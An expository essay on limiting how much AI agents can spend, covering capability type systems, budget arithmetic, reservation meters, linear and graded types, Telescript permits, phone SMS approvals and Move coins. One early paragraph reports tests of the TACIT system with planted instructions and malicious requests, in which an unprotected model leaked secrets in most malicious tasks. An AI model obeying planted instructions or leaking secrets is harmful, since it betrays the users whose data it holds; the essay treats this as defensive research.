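# Bounding how much an AI agent can do: linear types, cost analysis, gas metering and spending limits

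## Limits on kind and limits on quantity

A budget is a cap on how much of some resource a program may use. The resource can be money, calls to a paid service, or computation counted in steps or seconds. Such caps have long been common, as with disk quotas, prepaid phone cards and time limits on jobs in shared computing centres.

Language-model agents have made limits on quantity more important. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent runs the model in a loop with software tools, so that the model's output can trigger a database search, run code, send an email or buy a ticket. Every turn of the loop costs money, because the company that hosts the model bills by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, and some of the tools charge fees or transfer money. The model's output determines the sequence of turns during the run, and a loop that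 fails and retries can keep spending until somebody looks at the bill.

Most permission systems restrict the kind of action a program may take, and their vocabulary comes from programming language research. An effect is anything a program does beyond computing a result, such as writing a file or making a payment. A capability is an unforgeable value that gives a program that holds it the right to cause some effect; a program without a capability for the network cannot reach it. A type system sorts a program's values into classes, such as numbers or functions from text to text, and a compiler uses these classes to reject faulty programs before they run.

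*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in a system called TACIT. An agent in TACIT can use its tools only through short programs it writes in Scala, and the compiler works out from the types which capabilities each piece of code can reach. Code that processes secret documents must have a type with no capabilities, so it cannot send the secrets anywhere. In 131 trials on each of two models, using planted instructions and openly malicious requests, no secret reached the agent's output. With the protection off, one of the models, MiniMax M2.5, gave up secrets in 8 of the 11 malicious tasks.

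As a limit on kind this works very well. The same work also includes a banking example, in which the agent may call a function with this declaration:

`sendMoney(recipient: String, amount: Double, subject: String, date: String)`

The types require the recipient to be text and the amount to be a number. `Double` is Scala's usual type for decimal numbers, so 5 and 5,000,000 both pass. The declaration doesn't limit the number of calls either, so a loop that sends $5 a thousand times also passes the type checker. Odersky and colleagues wanted to prevent leaks and unauthorised actions, so this is not a defect by their own aims. But their other limits, on which network hosts, commands and folders an agent may use, are also limits on kind, and they use a sub-agent's "budget" to mean the set of capabilities that an outer agent has passed to it.

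Web permissions have the same gap. OAuth is the standard behind most screens that ask a user to let one application into an account on another. Each permission is a scope, a label such as "read access to the profile". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a 2023 specification from the IETF, the body that maintains the internet's protocols, goes beyond scopes on the grounds that they cannot express a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. Even that amount limits only the one transfer, and capping the total across transfers requires keeping a running total.

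### The budget as an inequality

Write c₁, c₂, …, cₙ for the costs of the actions in a run, and B for the budget. The requirement is

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

for every run the program can have, however large n turns out to be. Where the sum exceeds B, the excess is the overshoot.

An agent's total spending stays within a budget B if each action costs at most m, the agent takes at most N actions, and N × m ≤ B. Neither limit is enough alone, because the other quantity is still unrestricted. For example, five calls at no more than $0.20 each cannot cost more than $1.00 in total. This method is crude, and it leaves much of the budget unused if most calls cost a cent, but it doesn't require a running total of the money spent.

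If no cost is negative, the running total never falls, so a run that ends within the budget was within it throughout. Refunds are negative costs, so they allow a run to exceed the budget and still end within it. For example, a program with a $1 budget that buys a $3 ticket and then returns it ends with a total of zero, but it was $2 over budget until the refund. A cap on money at risk therefore has to hold after every action, not just at the end.

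### Three places to enforce it

A static check examines the program's text before it runs and rejects it unless every possible run stays within B. Metering tracks what the program uses as it runs and stops it at the limit. With enforcement by the counterparty, the party that supplies the service or moves the money refuses to go beyond B, whatever the program attempts. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a study of overspending by language-model agents, sorts existing tools in much the same way, into checks by the compiler, software around the calls, and refusals at the network.

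Where a budget is enforced determines what its owner has to trust. A static check depends on a correct compiler and accurate prices. A meter works only if every paid action passes through it, and if it sits in the same program as the agent's code, any code that bypasses the meter can exceed the budget. Khan, who builds such a tool, concedes that code outside the tool's trust boundary can always bypass it.

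A cap on the provider's own servers does not have that weakness. Amazon's model-hosting service, AWS Bedrock, can revoke access when a session passes a spending threshold, and the payment provider ATXP answers an agent whose wallet is empty with HTTP 402, the status code for "payment required". But each provider records only its own sales, so three providers that each cap an agent at $1 permit $3 in total. Khan also notes that Bedrock's session cap cannot divide a budget among several agents in one session.

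### Why no tool can compute every cost

No static check can compute the exact resource use of every program, because of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. TU Dortmund, a German technical university, explains the connection in its introduction to timing analysis. If a tool could compute the longest running time of any program, checking whether that time was finite would show whether the program stops.

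That argument concerns time, and most steps of a computation cost no money, but a small change adapts it to spending. Given any program M, we can build a second program that runs M for free and then makes one payment of $2. The second program exceeds a $1 budget exactly when M finishes. A tool that could always determine whether a program overspends could therefore determine whether M finishes. So no tool can determine in general whether a program will overspend, let alone exactly how much it will spend.

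Engineers have long dealt with this. The software in a car's brakes, for example, has to meet its deadlines on every run, so they must establish an upper bound on its running time before the car is sold. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) surveys how they do it. Programmers of such systems give every loop a maximum number of iterations, and either avoid recursion (a function calling itself) or limit its depth. The analysis then uses a simplified model of the program and the processor, which loses information, so the bound usually lies above the true worst case. The common industrial alternative is to run the program on test cases and record the longest time. Wilhelm and colleagues reject this for systems with hard deadlines, because the longest time in a set of tests will generally fall short of the worst case. The same objection applies to setting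 an agent's budget from a week of bills.

A small example shows how such a calculation goes for money. A program reads at most four documents and makes one model call on each, at up to $0.20. If an answer fails a test, the program makes a second call on that document at the same price. The analysis adds the costs of successive steps, takes the dearer branch wherever the program has a choice, and multiplies by the maximum number of iterations:

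4 × ($0.20 + $0.20) = $1.60

The static check rejects the program on a budget of $1.00 because the worst run could exceed it, even though a typical run with short documents and no second calls might cost $0.30. If the programmer had not written "at most four", there would be no bound to compute.

A meter has the opposite problem. It lets the same program run and stops it only if the cost would exceed a dollar, perhaps after the third document, with the money gone and the report unwritten. The blockchain Ethereum meters programs this way, in a unit called gas. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterised exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a running system. Such a monitor can enforce a spending cap because it needs only the history of the run and the price of the next action to tell whether that action would break the cap. But a monitor that can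 only halt a program cannot make it finish its work, and half-finished work can be worse than none, as when an agent has paid for the flight and has nothing left for the hotel.

Bounding cost statically is even harder for language-model agents, because the code to be checked does not exist when the run begins. TACIT's compiler checks each short program when the agent submits it. Such a check could perhaps also bound each program's cost, but the agent may submit any number of programs, so something must still keep a running total. A static cost check for an agent therefore seems likely to work alongside a meter rather than replace it.

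### Checking afterwards and reserving beforehand

Meters differ in when they check spending against the limit B. Suppose B is $1.00, an agent has already spent $0.95, and its next call can cost up to $0.20.

The simplest meter checks only past spending. Suppose an agent with a $1.00 limit has spent $0.95, and its next call could cost up to $0.20. The meter allows the call because the agent is still under the limit. If the call costs the full $0.20, the total reaches $1.15, and the meter blocks further calls only after the agent has overshot by $0.15. In general, this check lets an agent that makes one call at a time overshoot by almost the maximum price of a call. An overshoot of $0.15 is negligible, but under the same rule an agent that books flights could overshoot by the price of a flight.

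Reservation means setting aside the highest possible cost of an action before taking it, and returning the unused part afterwards. Here the meter would have to set aside $0.20, but only $0.05 remains, so it blocks the call and the total stays at $0.95.

The guarantee has a short proof. Let S be the money already spent and R the total now on reserve. The meter admits an action with highest possible cost m only if

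S + R + m ≤ B

and then adds m to R. When the action ends, with a true cost of c, S rises by c and R falls by m. Since c is at most m, the sum S + R does not rise at that point, and so it never exceeds B. The proof assumes that m really is an upper limit. If a call with a reservation of $0.20 comes in at $0.26, the total can end up six cents over. It also assumes that the meter completes one check before it starts the next, because two simultaneous calls could otherwise both claim the same money.

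Khan objects that current tools act too late. A budget alert or a "circuit breaker", which halts the agent once its spending crosses a threshold, reacts after the money has been spent. Khan makes the same objection to HTTP 402 refusals, because the request is already on its way when the refusal comes. That seems a lesser fault, since the refusal still prevents the payment.

Reservation can leave part of the budget unused, especially when m is far above the true cost. In the example, the meter refuses the next call even if it would have cost only $0.03, and $0.05 of the budget stays unused. Suppose instead that every call costs $0.05 and the meter reserves $0.20 for each. An agent that makes one call at a time stops after 17 calls, having spent $0.85, because an eighteenth reservation would bring the total to $1.05. With exact estimates it could have made 20. The loss is greater if the agent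 makes many calls at once, because five open calls reserve the whole dollar for work that will cost $0.25.

A reservation can realistically be four times the actual cost of a model call. The cost depends on the length of the input and of the answer. The caller can set a maximum length for the answer, but the answer is usually shorter, and the number of model tokens in the input is an estimate unless somebody counts them. Khan's default method uses the input's length in bytes and a safety margin, and reserves four to six times the actual cost. For a business that pays its provider in advance and runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50, Khan puts the reservations at $3,000 a day, to cover $500 of use. A business that pays afterwards ties up no cash, but its meter will still reject calls that the budget could have covered. Counting the input with the provider's own tokenizer, the software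 that splits text into model tokens, brings the reservation close to the true cost, but in Khan's measurements it also added about one to two seconds to each call.

### Linear and affine values

This arithmetic works only if there is a single record of the remaining budget. If a program holds its budget as an ordinary value, such as "$1.00 remaining", it can give a copy to each of two sub-agents. Each sub-agent can then correctly check its spending against its own copy and stay within $1.00, while the two together spend $2.00.

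Ordinary programming languages allow such copying because they treat values as facts. Park (2026), in *Lecture 25*, from a course at Korea University, contrasts facts with coins. Once a program has established that x is 5, it can safely use that fact any number of times, including zero, but a coin can be spent only once. A conventional type checker does not count uses, so it cannot distinguish a program that spends a coin once from one that spends it twice.

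The remedy came from logic, where two rules that most logicians take for granted govern how often a proof may use an assumption. The standard notation Γ ⊢ B means that B follows from the list of assumptions Γ.

- Contraction permits copying: if B follows from Γ, A, A, then it follows from Γ, A. One A can do the work of two.
- Weakening permits discarding: if B follows from Γ, then it follows from Γ, A. An assumption may go unused.

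Pientka (2025), in *Introduction to Logical Foundations*, uses money to illustrate contraction, the rule in ordinary logic that lets a proof use an assumption more than once. In the example, a coffee costs two dollars and the buyer has one. A proof can use the assumption of one dollar twice to derive "a dollar and a dollar", so it can validly conclude that the buyer can get the coffee for half its price.

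Linear logic, which the logician Jean-Yves Girard devised, withdraws both rules for ordinary assumptions. When a proof divides into two parts, each assumption has to go to one part or the other, so the single dollar can supply the first half of the coffee's price or the second and nothing remains for the other half. Wadler (1993), in *A taste of linear logic*, calls it "a logic of realistic accounting" and explains how to turn it into a type system, in which a program that eats its cake and still has it contains a type error. A value of linear type must be used exactly once. Affine logic withdraws contraction and keeps weakening, and a value of affine type may be used at most once. (Graded types generalise the idea by stating in the type how many uses a value has.)

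Rust treats most values that own a resource as affine. When a program assigns such a value to a new name or passes it to a function, ownership moves and the compiler rejects any later use of the old name. A program may also let the value go out of scope, and Rust then releases the resource. Park adds that a value the program may copy freely must not contain one it may not copy, since copying the container would copy the contents.

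Affine types are enough to enforce a spending cap. If a sub-agent receives $0.30 and loses track of it, nobody can spend that $0.30, so the total spent is lower than it might have been. Khan chooses affine over linear budgets because a dropped budget can only lead to underspending. Similarly, a program that drops the refund at the end of a reservation wastes part of its allowance but breaks no limit.

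Conservation of value is a stricter requirement. Suppose a program's values are coins, and a transfer takes ten coins out of one account but a bug stops it from adding them to the other. An affine checker accepts this program because no coin is used twice, even though the owner loses ten coins. A linear checker rejects it because each coin must be used exactly once.

Neither discipline does arithmetic. An affine type stops a program from using one budget twice, but it would not by itself stop a faulty function from splitting $1.00 into two budgets of $0.60, or stop other code from creating a budget from nothing. Khan's design handles the amounts with ordinary subtraction at run time, and makes the function that creates budgets private, available only to code on an operator-approved list.

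## Telescript permits and paid text messages: allowances before language models

Software agents that could run up costs for their owners were on the market in the 1990s. The company General Magic designed Telescript, a programming language for mobile agents, which are programs that move from one computer to another while they run. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes how an agent would travel to a server, deal with a seller's program there, and return with theatre tickets or a list of camera prices. Its owner can disconnect while it is away, so nobody is watching if the agent goes wrong on somebody else's computer.

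### What a permit limited

Telescript therefore gave every agent a permit, and the engine, the program that ran the agents on each computer, enforced it. Part of the permit limited kind, with yes-or-no entries for actions such as travelling or creating other agents. The rest mostly limited quantity. General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995) lists three resources:

- `age`, the number of seconds since the agent's creation
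- `extent`, the agent's present size in bytes
- `charges`, the number of teleclicks that the agent has had to pay since its creation

A teleclick was a unit of account. The manual defines the allowance more broadly than White, who describes it as an amount of computation. The engine could charge teleclicks for its services, and so could other agents and places if their own permits allowed it. *Info on Telescript*, an early description of the system, gives the example of a place that requires 30 teleclicks from an agent before letting it use a resource. Prices could vary by place and over time.

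Only `charges` is a budget in the sense of a limit B on total cost. The size limit applies to the agent's size at each moment, and its age increases regardless of what it does.

### Narrowing and dividing the allowance

Besides an agent's owner, the operator of a region (a group of computers) could set a permit for every agent that entered, and so could each place within the region, such as a ticket shop. For each resource, the engine applied the smallest of the limits. If the owner allowed 1,000 teleclicks, the region allowed 600, and the place set no limit, the agent could use 600. When the agent left, the limits set by that region and place lapsed, and the next region and place imposed their own.

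When an agent created another agent, the engine subtracted the new agent's allowance from its creator's. An agent with 100 teleclicks could give 30 to a new one and keep 70, so the two together could still spend only 100. Agents could therefore delegate an allowance without copying it, which the engine ensured by subtraction at run time instead of through a type system. An agent with a finite allowance could not create one with an unlimited allowance, because the manual defines "unlimited" as greater than every number.

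The manual's permit rules don't make the same subtraction for time. A new agent's age limit could be as high as its creator's, and its age started from zero, so an agent with a one-hour limit could apparently use its last minute to create a successor with a full hour. To prevent an endless series of successors, the owner had to rely on the teleclick allowance or forbid the agent to create others.

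### When the allowance ran out

An agent that tried to use more than its permit allowed was destroyed by the engine, along with whatever it had found out.

The rule applied when an agent tried to exceed its limit, so the agent never went over it. To soften the rule, an agent could set itself a stricter temporary limit. If it tried to exceed that limit, the engine only raised an error, which the agent's own code could handle.

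White's example program, a shopping agent, uses this feature to save some of its allowance for the trip home. It travels to a warehouse and waits for a product's price to fall to its owner's chosen level. Before leaving, it limits itself to 90% of its time and teleclicks. If it has 1,000 teleclicks, it gets an error when it tries to use more than 900, gives up on the purchase and uses the last 100 to return and report. But the 10% is a guess and may not be enough, so if the trip home takes 120 teleclicks, the engine destroys the agent on the way.

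Teleclicks also didn't cover the largest expenses. In another of White's scenarios, an agent orders a film and a pizza every Friday and charges both to its owner's Visa card. The sellers' programs check that the name on the card matches the agent's owner, which restricts whose card the agent can use but not how much it can charge. The permit has no dollar limit either, so an agent well within its teleclick allowance could order a hundred pizzas instead of one.

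Gray, Kotz and colleagues (1998), in *D'Agents*, point out that Telescript assumed every machine was trustworthy, and so could use simple counters that went down as the agent travelled. A dishonest host could presumably have raised them again. Even with honest hosts, according to the manual, a trip could in rare cases accidentally duplicate an agent. If the duplicate kept the original's permit, the two could spend the same allowance twice.

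An older operating system, KeyKOS, avoided both the copying problem and the destruction of unfinished work, though only within one computer. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) explains that a program could run only while it held a key, KeyKOS's word for a capability, to a meter with processor time left. A program could copy its meter key, but the copy gave no extra time because it led to the same counter. Each meter belonged to a larger one, and a running program drew on every meter in the chain, so subdividing an allowance could not increase the total. When a meter reached zero, the system paused the program and called a "keeper", a separate program that could refill the meter and let the work resume. Space banks limited storage in a similar way. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues) gives the example of a department that buys a megabyte and receives a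 key to a bank of 256 four-kilobyte pages. A bank can have smaller banks under it.

AT&T built a service on Telescript, France Telecom took a licence, and AT&T, Sony and the Japanese telephone company NTT announced a joint venture in 1995. White later discussed Telescript's place on the World Wide Web in an interview with the trade journal Pen-Based Computing. General Magic then sold Telescript as part of a web-server package called Tabriz, but had withdrawn Telescript by 1998. Gray and colleagues report the withdrawal but give no reason. One likely obstacle is that agents could visit only computers that ran the Telescript engine. White also wrote in 1996 that the electronic marketplace the agents were meant for did not yet exist. The permits seem an unlikely cause, since Gray and colleagues found that nearly all mobile-agent systems protected their machines in much the same way.

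### One approval for many text messages

By the mid-2000s, people were downloading small programs onto their phones, and a program that sent text messages could cost its user money. Malicious programs could exploit this by sending messages to premium-rate numbers. The standard Java platform for phones, MIDP, required the user to approve every message as the program sent it. A program that invited thirty people to a party would interrupt its user thirty times.

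Asking once for approval of the whole list avoids repeated interruptions, but the system must then enforce the list. Counting messages is not enough, because a program with approval for three messages to friends could send three to a premium-rate number. The approval has to record which numbers the program may text and how many times.

Aspinall, Maier and Stark (2007), in *Monitoring External Resources in Java MIDP*, present a Java library that lets a program obtain approval in advance, which they call "block booking", and stops any attempt to exceed what was approved. Their companion paper, *Safety Guarantees from Explicit Resource Management* (2008), presents a small programming language in which a proof can make the run-time checks unnecessary.

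In that language, a value called a resource manager holds the approvals. Its contents are a multiset, a collection in which the same item can appear more than once, and each item permits one message to one number. Functions receive the manager as an argument and return what is left of it, so the program's text shows where every approval goes. Four operations do most of the work:

- `enable` asks the user, or a stored policy, to approve a set of messages. It puts the approved ones in the manager and returns the rest.
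- `split` moves chosen approvals into a second manager.
- `assertAtLeast` halts the program with an error if a manager lacks a required approval.
- `consume` destroys a manager and any approvals in it.

The manager has a linear type, the only one in the language, so a program cannot copy a manager to use the same approval twice. Each operation uses up the manager it receives and returns a new one, so the program cannot go back to an earlier manager that still holds a used approval. Aspinall and colleagues show that, as a program runs, only `enable` can raise the total of all approvals and only `consume` can lower it.

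An affine type would be enough to prevent extra messages, just as it would be for a spending cap. The linear type also requires the program to account for every approval and to call `consume` even on an empty manager.

### Sending three messages

Suppose the recipient list is Ana, Ben, Ana. The bulk-messaging program turns the list into a request for two messages to Ana and one to Ben, creates an empty manager, and calls `enable`. If the user refuses any part of the request, the program destroys the manager and ends without sending anything. If the user approves the whole request, the program runs as follows.

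| Step | Approvals left in the manager |
|---|---|
| The user approves the list | Ana, Ana, Ben |
| The program texts Ana | Ana, Ben |
| The program texts Ben | Ana |
| The program texts Ana again | none |

For each message, the program splits off one approval for that number, checks that it has the approval, sends the message, and consumes the approval. At the end, it checks that the manager is empty.

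If a bug makes the program try to text Ben a second time at the end, the split yields no approval for him, and `assertAtLeast` halts the program before the fourth message goes out. This is metering with a separate count for each phone number, and it already guarantees that the program sends only messages the user has approved.

### Proving that the checks never fail

The static check shows that a correct program would pass all these run-time checks, whatever the list contains. For each function, it specifies a condition that must hold before the call and what the call does to the manager. Let L be the multiset of numbers on the list, m the manager's contents before a call, and m′ its contents after. The sign ⊎ adds two multisets, so {Ana} ⊎ {Ana, Ben} is {Ana, Ana, Ben}.

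The function that sends one message requires m to contain an approval for that number, and it removes exactly one:

m = m′ ⊎ {number}

The function that works through the list requires m to contain all of L, and it removes exactly L:

m = m′ ⊎ L

The second statement follows from the first by induction. If the manager covers every message still to be sent, it covers the next one. Sending that message uses one approval and removes one entry from the remaining work, so the manager still covers the rest.

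It remains to show that the manager covers the whole list at the start. Let r be the part of the request that the user refuses. `enable` began with an empty manager and puts every requested message either in the manager or in r, so

L = m ⊎ r

The program continues only if r is empty, and in that case m = L. Sending the whole list then removes everything, so the final check for an empty manager also succeeds.

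This argument holds for a list of any length and for any answer the user gives. Unlike the document-reading program, this one doesn't need a fixed bound such as "at most four", because its budget is whatever the user approves during the run. The proof shows that the messages sent match that budget.

Once a program has passed, the compiler can remove the managers and their checks without changing what the program does, but it must keep the request for approval. The phone then enforces the limit without a meter.

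Like a meter, the proof covers only messages sent through the function that checks the manager. That function is built on a primitive that takes a text and a phone number, with no manager and no conditions. A program that called the primitive directly would pass the same static check, so the phone must prevent downloaded code from calling it. The approvals also count messages, so the total cost depends on what the operator charges for each one.

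### Stopping midway or refusing to start

A Telescript agent with the same list and an allowance for only two messages would text Ana and Ben, and the engine would destroy it when it tried to send the third. Its owner would not overspend, but the job would be unfinished and the agent could not report how far it had got. The bulk-messaging program avoids this because it gets the user's answer before it sends anything. Block booking would provide this benefit even with run-time checks alone.

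A run-time check stops the program with the bug that texts Ben twice only after it has sent three messages. A phone that accepts only proved programs would reject it before it sent any, because the static check cannot establish that an approval exists for the fourth. The phone could instead run the program with the run-time checks left in. Aspinall and colleagues count this as an advantage of their design, since a failed proof makes the program less efficient but no less safe. A phone also need not reject a correct program just because the prover could not verify it.

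Such failures were a real prospect. The conditions involve arithmetic on whole numbers, and no algorithm can settle every question of that kind. Aspinall and colleagues used an automatic solver with a simplified treatment of multiplication and division. Even so, they had to guide it by hand through some steps, for a program of a few dozen lines. (Resource Aware ML, a language for cost analysis, infers many of its bounds automatically.)

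The research was part of MOBIUS, a European project on proof-carrying code, in which a downloaded program comes with a proof that the phone can check. The phone would not have to trust the program's author, but the proof would have to be small and simple enough to check with little memory and processing power. For bulk messaging, the proof would have to include the logical steps the solver had worked out. Aspinall and colleagues left it to further research to find a suitable format for those steps and simpler kinds of condition that a machine could always decide.

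## Linear types and the coins of the Move language

Aspinall and colleagues gave their phone library's resource manager a linear type so that no program could use one approval twice. The rule behind linear types now protects money on public blockchains. Girard published linear logic in 1987, and Wadler based a type system on it in the 1990 paper *Linear types can change the world!*. The paper's abstract appears in *Linear Logic*, Wadler's annotated list of papers.

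### The rule for applying a function

A type checker derives statements such as

c : Coin ⊢ c : Coin

The list on the left names the variables that an expression may use, with their types. The right side gives the expression and its type. In a linear system, this statement holds only if c is the sole entry on the list. The type A ⊸ B belongs to functions that consume a value of type A and return one of type B, and the rule for applying such a function is

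if Γ₁ ⊢ f : A ⊸ B and Γ₂ ⊢ a : A, then Γ₁, Γ₂ ⊢ f a : B

where Γ₁ and Γ₂ have no variable in common. Each variable therefore goes either to the function or to its argument. An ordinary type checker gives both of them the full list.

Suppose a library function `buy` takes two coins, one after the other, and returns a ticket. A program with a single coin c tries to pay with it twice by calling `buy c c`. The checker reads this as the function `buy c` applied to the argument c, and it has two ways to assign the coin:

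- If the argument gets the coin, the checker has to find a type for `buy c` with an empty list, and no rule gives a type to a variable that is missing from the list.
- If `buy c` gets the coin, the second c has the empty list and fails for the same reason.

One variable cannot be divided any other way, so the program has no typing derivation and the compiler rejects it. The call `buy c d`, which uses two coins c and d, passes. A program that ignores its coin is also rejected, because the coin must go to some part of the program, and only an expression that uses the coin can remove it from the list.

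The halting problem doesn't prevent this check, because the checker looks at where a variable occurs in the program's text, without predicting how long the program will run. Even a function that calls itself forever cannot duplicate a coin, since each call has to receive its coin from the previous one.

### From exactly once to at most three times

Most values in a program need to be used more than once, so linear logic marks things in unlimited supply with !. In one of Wadler's examples, A stands for a ten-zloty note, which buys one pizza, and !A stands for an endless supply of these notes, which buys any number of pizzas. A budget of three searches falls between a single use and unlimited use.

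Girard, Scedrov and Scott filled this gap in 1992 with bounded linear logic, which adds a number to the mark, so that a proof may use !₂A at most twice. They were studying computations whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, but later researchers applied the idea more widely. In McBride and Atkey's quantitative type theory, every variable has a quantity. The quantities can come from any semiring, a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that behave much like those of whole numbers. The language Idris 2 is built on this theory, but according to *Idris 2* (2021), it offers only three quantities: zero uses, exactly one use, and unrestricted use. A programmer therefore cannot use them to set a limit of three uses.

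Granule, a research language that Orchard, Liepelt and Eades (2019), in *Quantitative Program Reasoning with Graded Modal Types*, introduced, does have whole numbers. It writes the number, called a grade, in square brackets after the type. Suppose a value of type `Search` is the permission to make one paid search, and `query` uses up one permission per call. A travel planner might then look like this:

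```
plan : Search [3] → Report
plan [s] = merge (pair (query s "flights") (query s "trains"))
                 (query s "hotels")
```

The application rule now has an extra clause. If the function uses a graded variable r times and the argument uses it t times, the whole expression uses it r + t times. The checker works outwards from the single calls:

| Part of the program | Uses of s |
|---|---|
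| `query s "flights"` | 1 |
| `query s "trains"` | 1 |
| The pair of both | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| `query s "hotels"` | 1 |
| The whole body | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The total matches the grade, so the program passes. If the programmer adds a fourth search, the total becomes 4 and the compiler rejects the program before any search runs.

In Granule, a plain 3 means exactly three, so Granule would also reject a planner that stops after two searches. To set a budget, the programmer would write `Search [0..3]`, which allows zero to three uses. In the same notation, a linear value has grade 1..1 and an affine value has grade 0..1.

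Grades also track delegation. If another function calls `plan` twice with the same permission, the checker requires a grade of 2 × 3 = 6. A caller with a grade of 3 therefore cannot pass the full allowance to each of two helpers. If each search costs at most $0.20, the grade of 3 limits one call of `plan` to $0.60. This is the N × m bound from the beginning. The compiler checks only N, the number of searches, so someone else has to guarantee m, the maximum cost of each search.

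All of this works only if the program cannot make new permissions. Orchard and colleagues illustrate the problem with truth values. A function may not copy a value of unknown type, but it may inspect a truth value, find that it is `True`, and return two new `True`s. A program could multiply permissions in the same way if any code could construct them. The permission type must therefore hide how its values are made. In 2019 Granule programmers could not yet define such types themselves, although the language had some built in, such as file handles.

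### When the count depends on the input

If a planner makes one search for every city on a list, the number of searches depends on the list's length. Granule handles this by allowing variables in grades. Orchard and colleagues' function `rep` builds a list of n copies of a value, and its type gives that value the grade n. The checker confirms this case by case. For n = 0 the function doesn't use the value, and for larger n it uses the value once and calls itself for the remaining n − 1 copies, for a total of 1 + (n − 1) = n uses. Another example pads a list of length n to length m, and its type requires it to use the padding element exactly m − n times.

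A search function could likewise have a grade of n, where n is the number of cities. To call it on a budget of three, the caller has to show that n ≤ 3, and the compiler passes such conditions to an automatic solver. If a user supplies the list at run time, its length isn't known in advance, so the program must first test the length or cut the list to three cities. This run-time step establishes the condition n ≤ 3 that the static check needs.

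A program with branches needs a range as its grade. One that repeats a search only if the first attempt fails makes one or two calls, so its grade is 1..2. For at most four documents, the checker multiplies 0..4 by 1..2 and gets 0..8. At $0.20 a call, the upper bound is $1.60, the same as in the earlier calculation by hand. A loop that retries until the answer is good enough has no upper bound on its calls, so the only range that fits is 0..∞.

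### Money in a linear type

Linear logic can represent money by treating each coin as a separate assumption, so three coins have the type C ⊗ C ⊗ C, where ⊗ means "both". Blackshear, Dill and colleagues (2020) object in *Resources* that each amount then has a different type, so no single function could add two arbitrary amounts. Their language, Move, instead puts an ordinary whole number inside a value of linear type. The type system prevents programs from copying or discarding that value, while ordinary arithmetic determines the number inside it.

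Facebook's engineers designed Move for Libra, a payment network the company announced in 2019 and later abandoned. The blockchains Sui and Aptos now use Move for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold money and that anyone can call.

Blackshear and colleagues use a small bank to explain the need for linear types. In Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, the bank keeps a table of customer balances. Its withdrawal function reads a customer's balance, sends that amount, and then sets the balance to zero. But sending money in Solidity can run the recipient's code, which can call the withdrawal function again while the old balance is still in the table. An attack of this kind on a fund called the DAO took more than $60 million. In the Move version, the customer holds a `Credit` value of linear type. The withdrawal function takes the credit and destroys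 it, so the customer can't use it in a second call.

In current versions of Move, four abilities determine what a program may do with a type. *MoveScanner* (2025), a study of security risks in Move contracts, notes that asset types typically have `key` and `store` but lack `copy` and `drop`.

| Ability | What it permits | Typical asset type |
|---|---|---|
| `copy` | duplicating the value | no |
| `drop` | discarding the value | no |
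| `store` | keeping the value inside another stored value | yes |
| `key` | saving the value directly in the blockchain's storage | yes |

Move's `copy` and `drop` abilities correspond to contraction and weakening, so a type with `drop` but not `copy` is affine. A coin type has neither ability and is linear.

Only the module (unit of code) that defines a type can create or destroy values of that type. Other code has to call the functions the module offers. Move thus meets the requirement that Granule's users could not yet meet for their own types.

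A blockchain must also expect hostile programs. If only the compiler enforced linearity, an attacker could skip it and submit bytecode, the low-level instructions that the blockchain runs. Move therefore checks the bytecode when it loads a program. The bytecode has separate instructions for moving and copying a variable, and Move forbids using the copy instruction on coins. It also forbids overwriting a variable that holds a coin, and returning from a function while a local variable still holds one. A program that stops halfway with an error cannot lose coins either, because the blockchain undoes the whole transaction.

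Blackshear and colleagues proved a conservation theorem about this design. They give every resource, Move's term for a value of such a type, a unique tag. If R₀ is the set of tags at the start of a run and Rₙ the set at the end, then

Rₙ = (R₀ ∪ created) \ destroyed

where the sign \ means "without", and only the declaring module can create or destroy. The proof goes through the instructions one at a time and finds that all others leave the set of tags unchanged. It covers programs without function calls, on an interpreter that makes its checks during the run. The real system relies on the load-time check to make some of these checks unnecessary, and Blackshear and colleagues left a formal treatment of that check to later work.

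### A payment of 30

The theorem is about the number of containers, so changing the amount inside one from 100 to 1,000 would not violate it. Keeping amounts correct depends entirely on the module that defines the coin. In Libra's version, the two main functions for this were `withdraw`, which splits a coin in two, and `deposit`, which joins one coin to another.

Suppose a customer has a coin of 100, a shop has a coin of 45, and the customer owes the shop 30. The program calls `withdraw` with the amount 30. The function subtracts 30 from the customer's coin and creates a new coin of 30. The program then passes the new coin to `deposit`, which destroys it and adds its value to the shop's coin.

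| Step | Customer's coin | Payment coin | Shop's coin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | none | 45 | 145 |
| After `withdraw` | 70 | 30 | 45 | 145 |
| After `deposit` | 70 | none | 75 | 145 |

A program that deposits the payment coin twice fails the load-time check, because the first deposit has already consumed the coin. If the programmer forgets the deposit, the check fails because the coin is still in a local variable when the function returns. An attempt to withdraw 130 passes the check but fails when the program runs, because Move stops a program if a subtraction would give a negative result. The transaction then has no effect.

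Libra's coin module also recorded the total supply, and its invariant was that the values of all coins add up to this total. Splitting and joining coins left the sum unchanged. Only a privileged user could call the function that minted new money, and that function had to raise the recorded total by the amount minted. Since code outside the module could not change a coin's value directly, a reviewer could establish the invariant for the whole blockchain by reading this one module.

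### What an authorised caller may still do

The amount in `withdraw` is an ordinary number, as in Odersky and colleagues' `sendMoney`, so the types put no limit on it. Libra also let an account's owner extract a `WithdrawCap`, a linear capability to take money from the account. The account module allowed at most one per account. But `withdraw` borrows this capability without consuming it, so the holder can use it repeatedly until the account is empty.

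A linear type does offer a simple way to limit spending, which is to hand over a coin instead of access to the account. An agent that receives a coin of 30 can split it among helpers or spend it in one go, but it cannot get more than 30 out of it. The owner has to set this money aside in advance, as with any reservation. Alternatively, Blackshear and colleagues suggest placing the `WithdrawCap` inside another resource whose module adds conditions, such as a list of permitted recipients or a date before which nobody may withdraw. A running total with a limit B could presumably go in the same place, but the programmer would have to write it correctly. (Many blockchain tokens come with an allowance mechanism for this purpose.)

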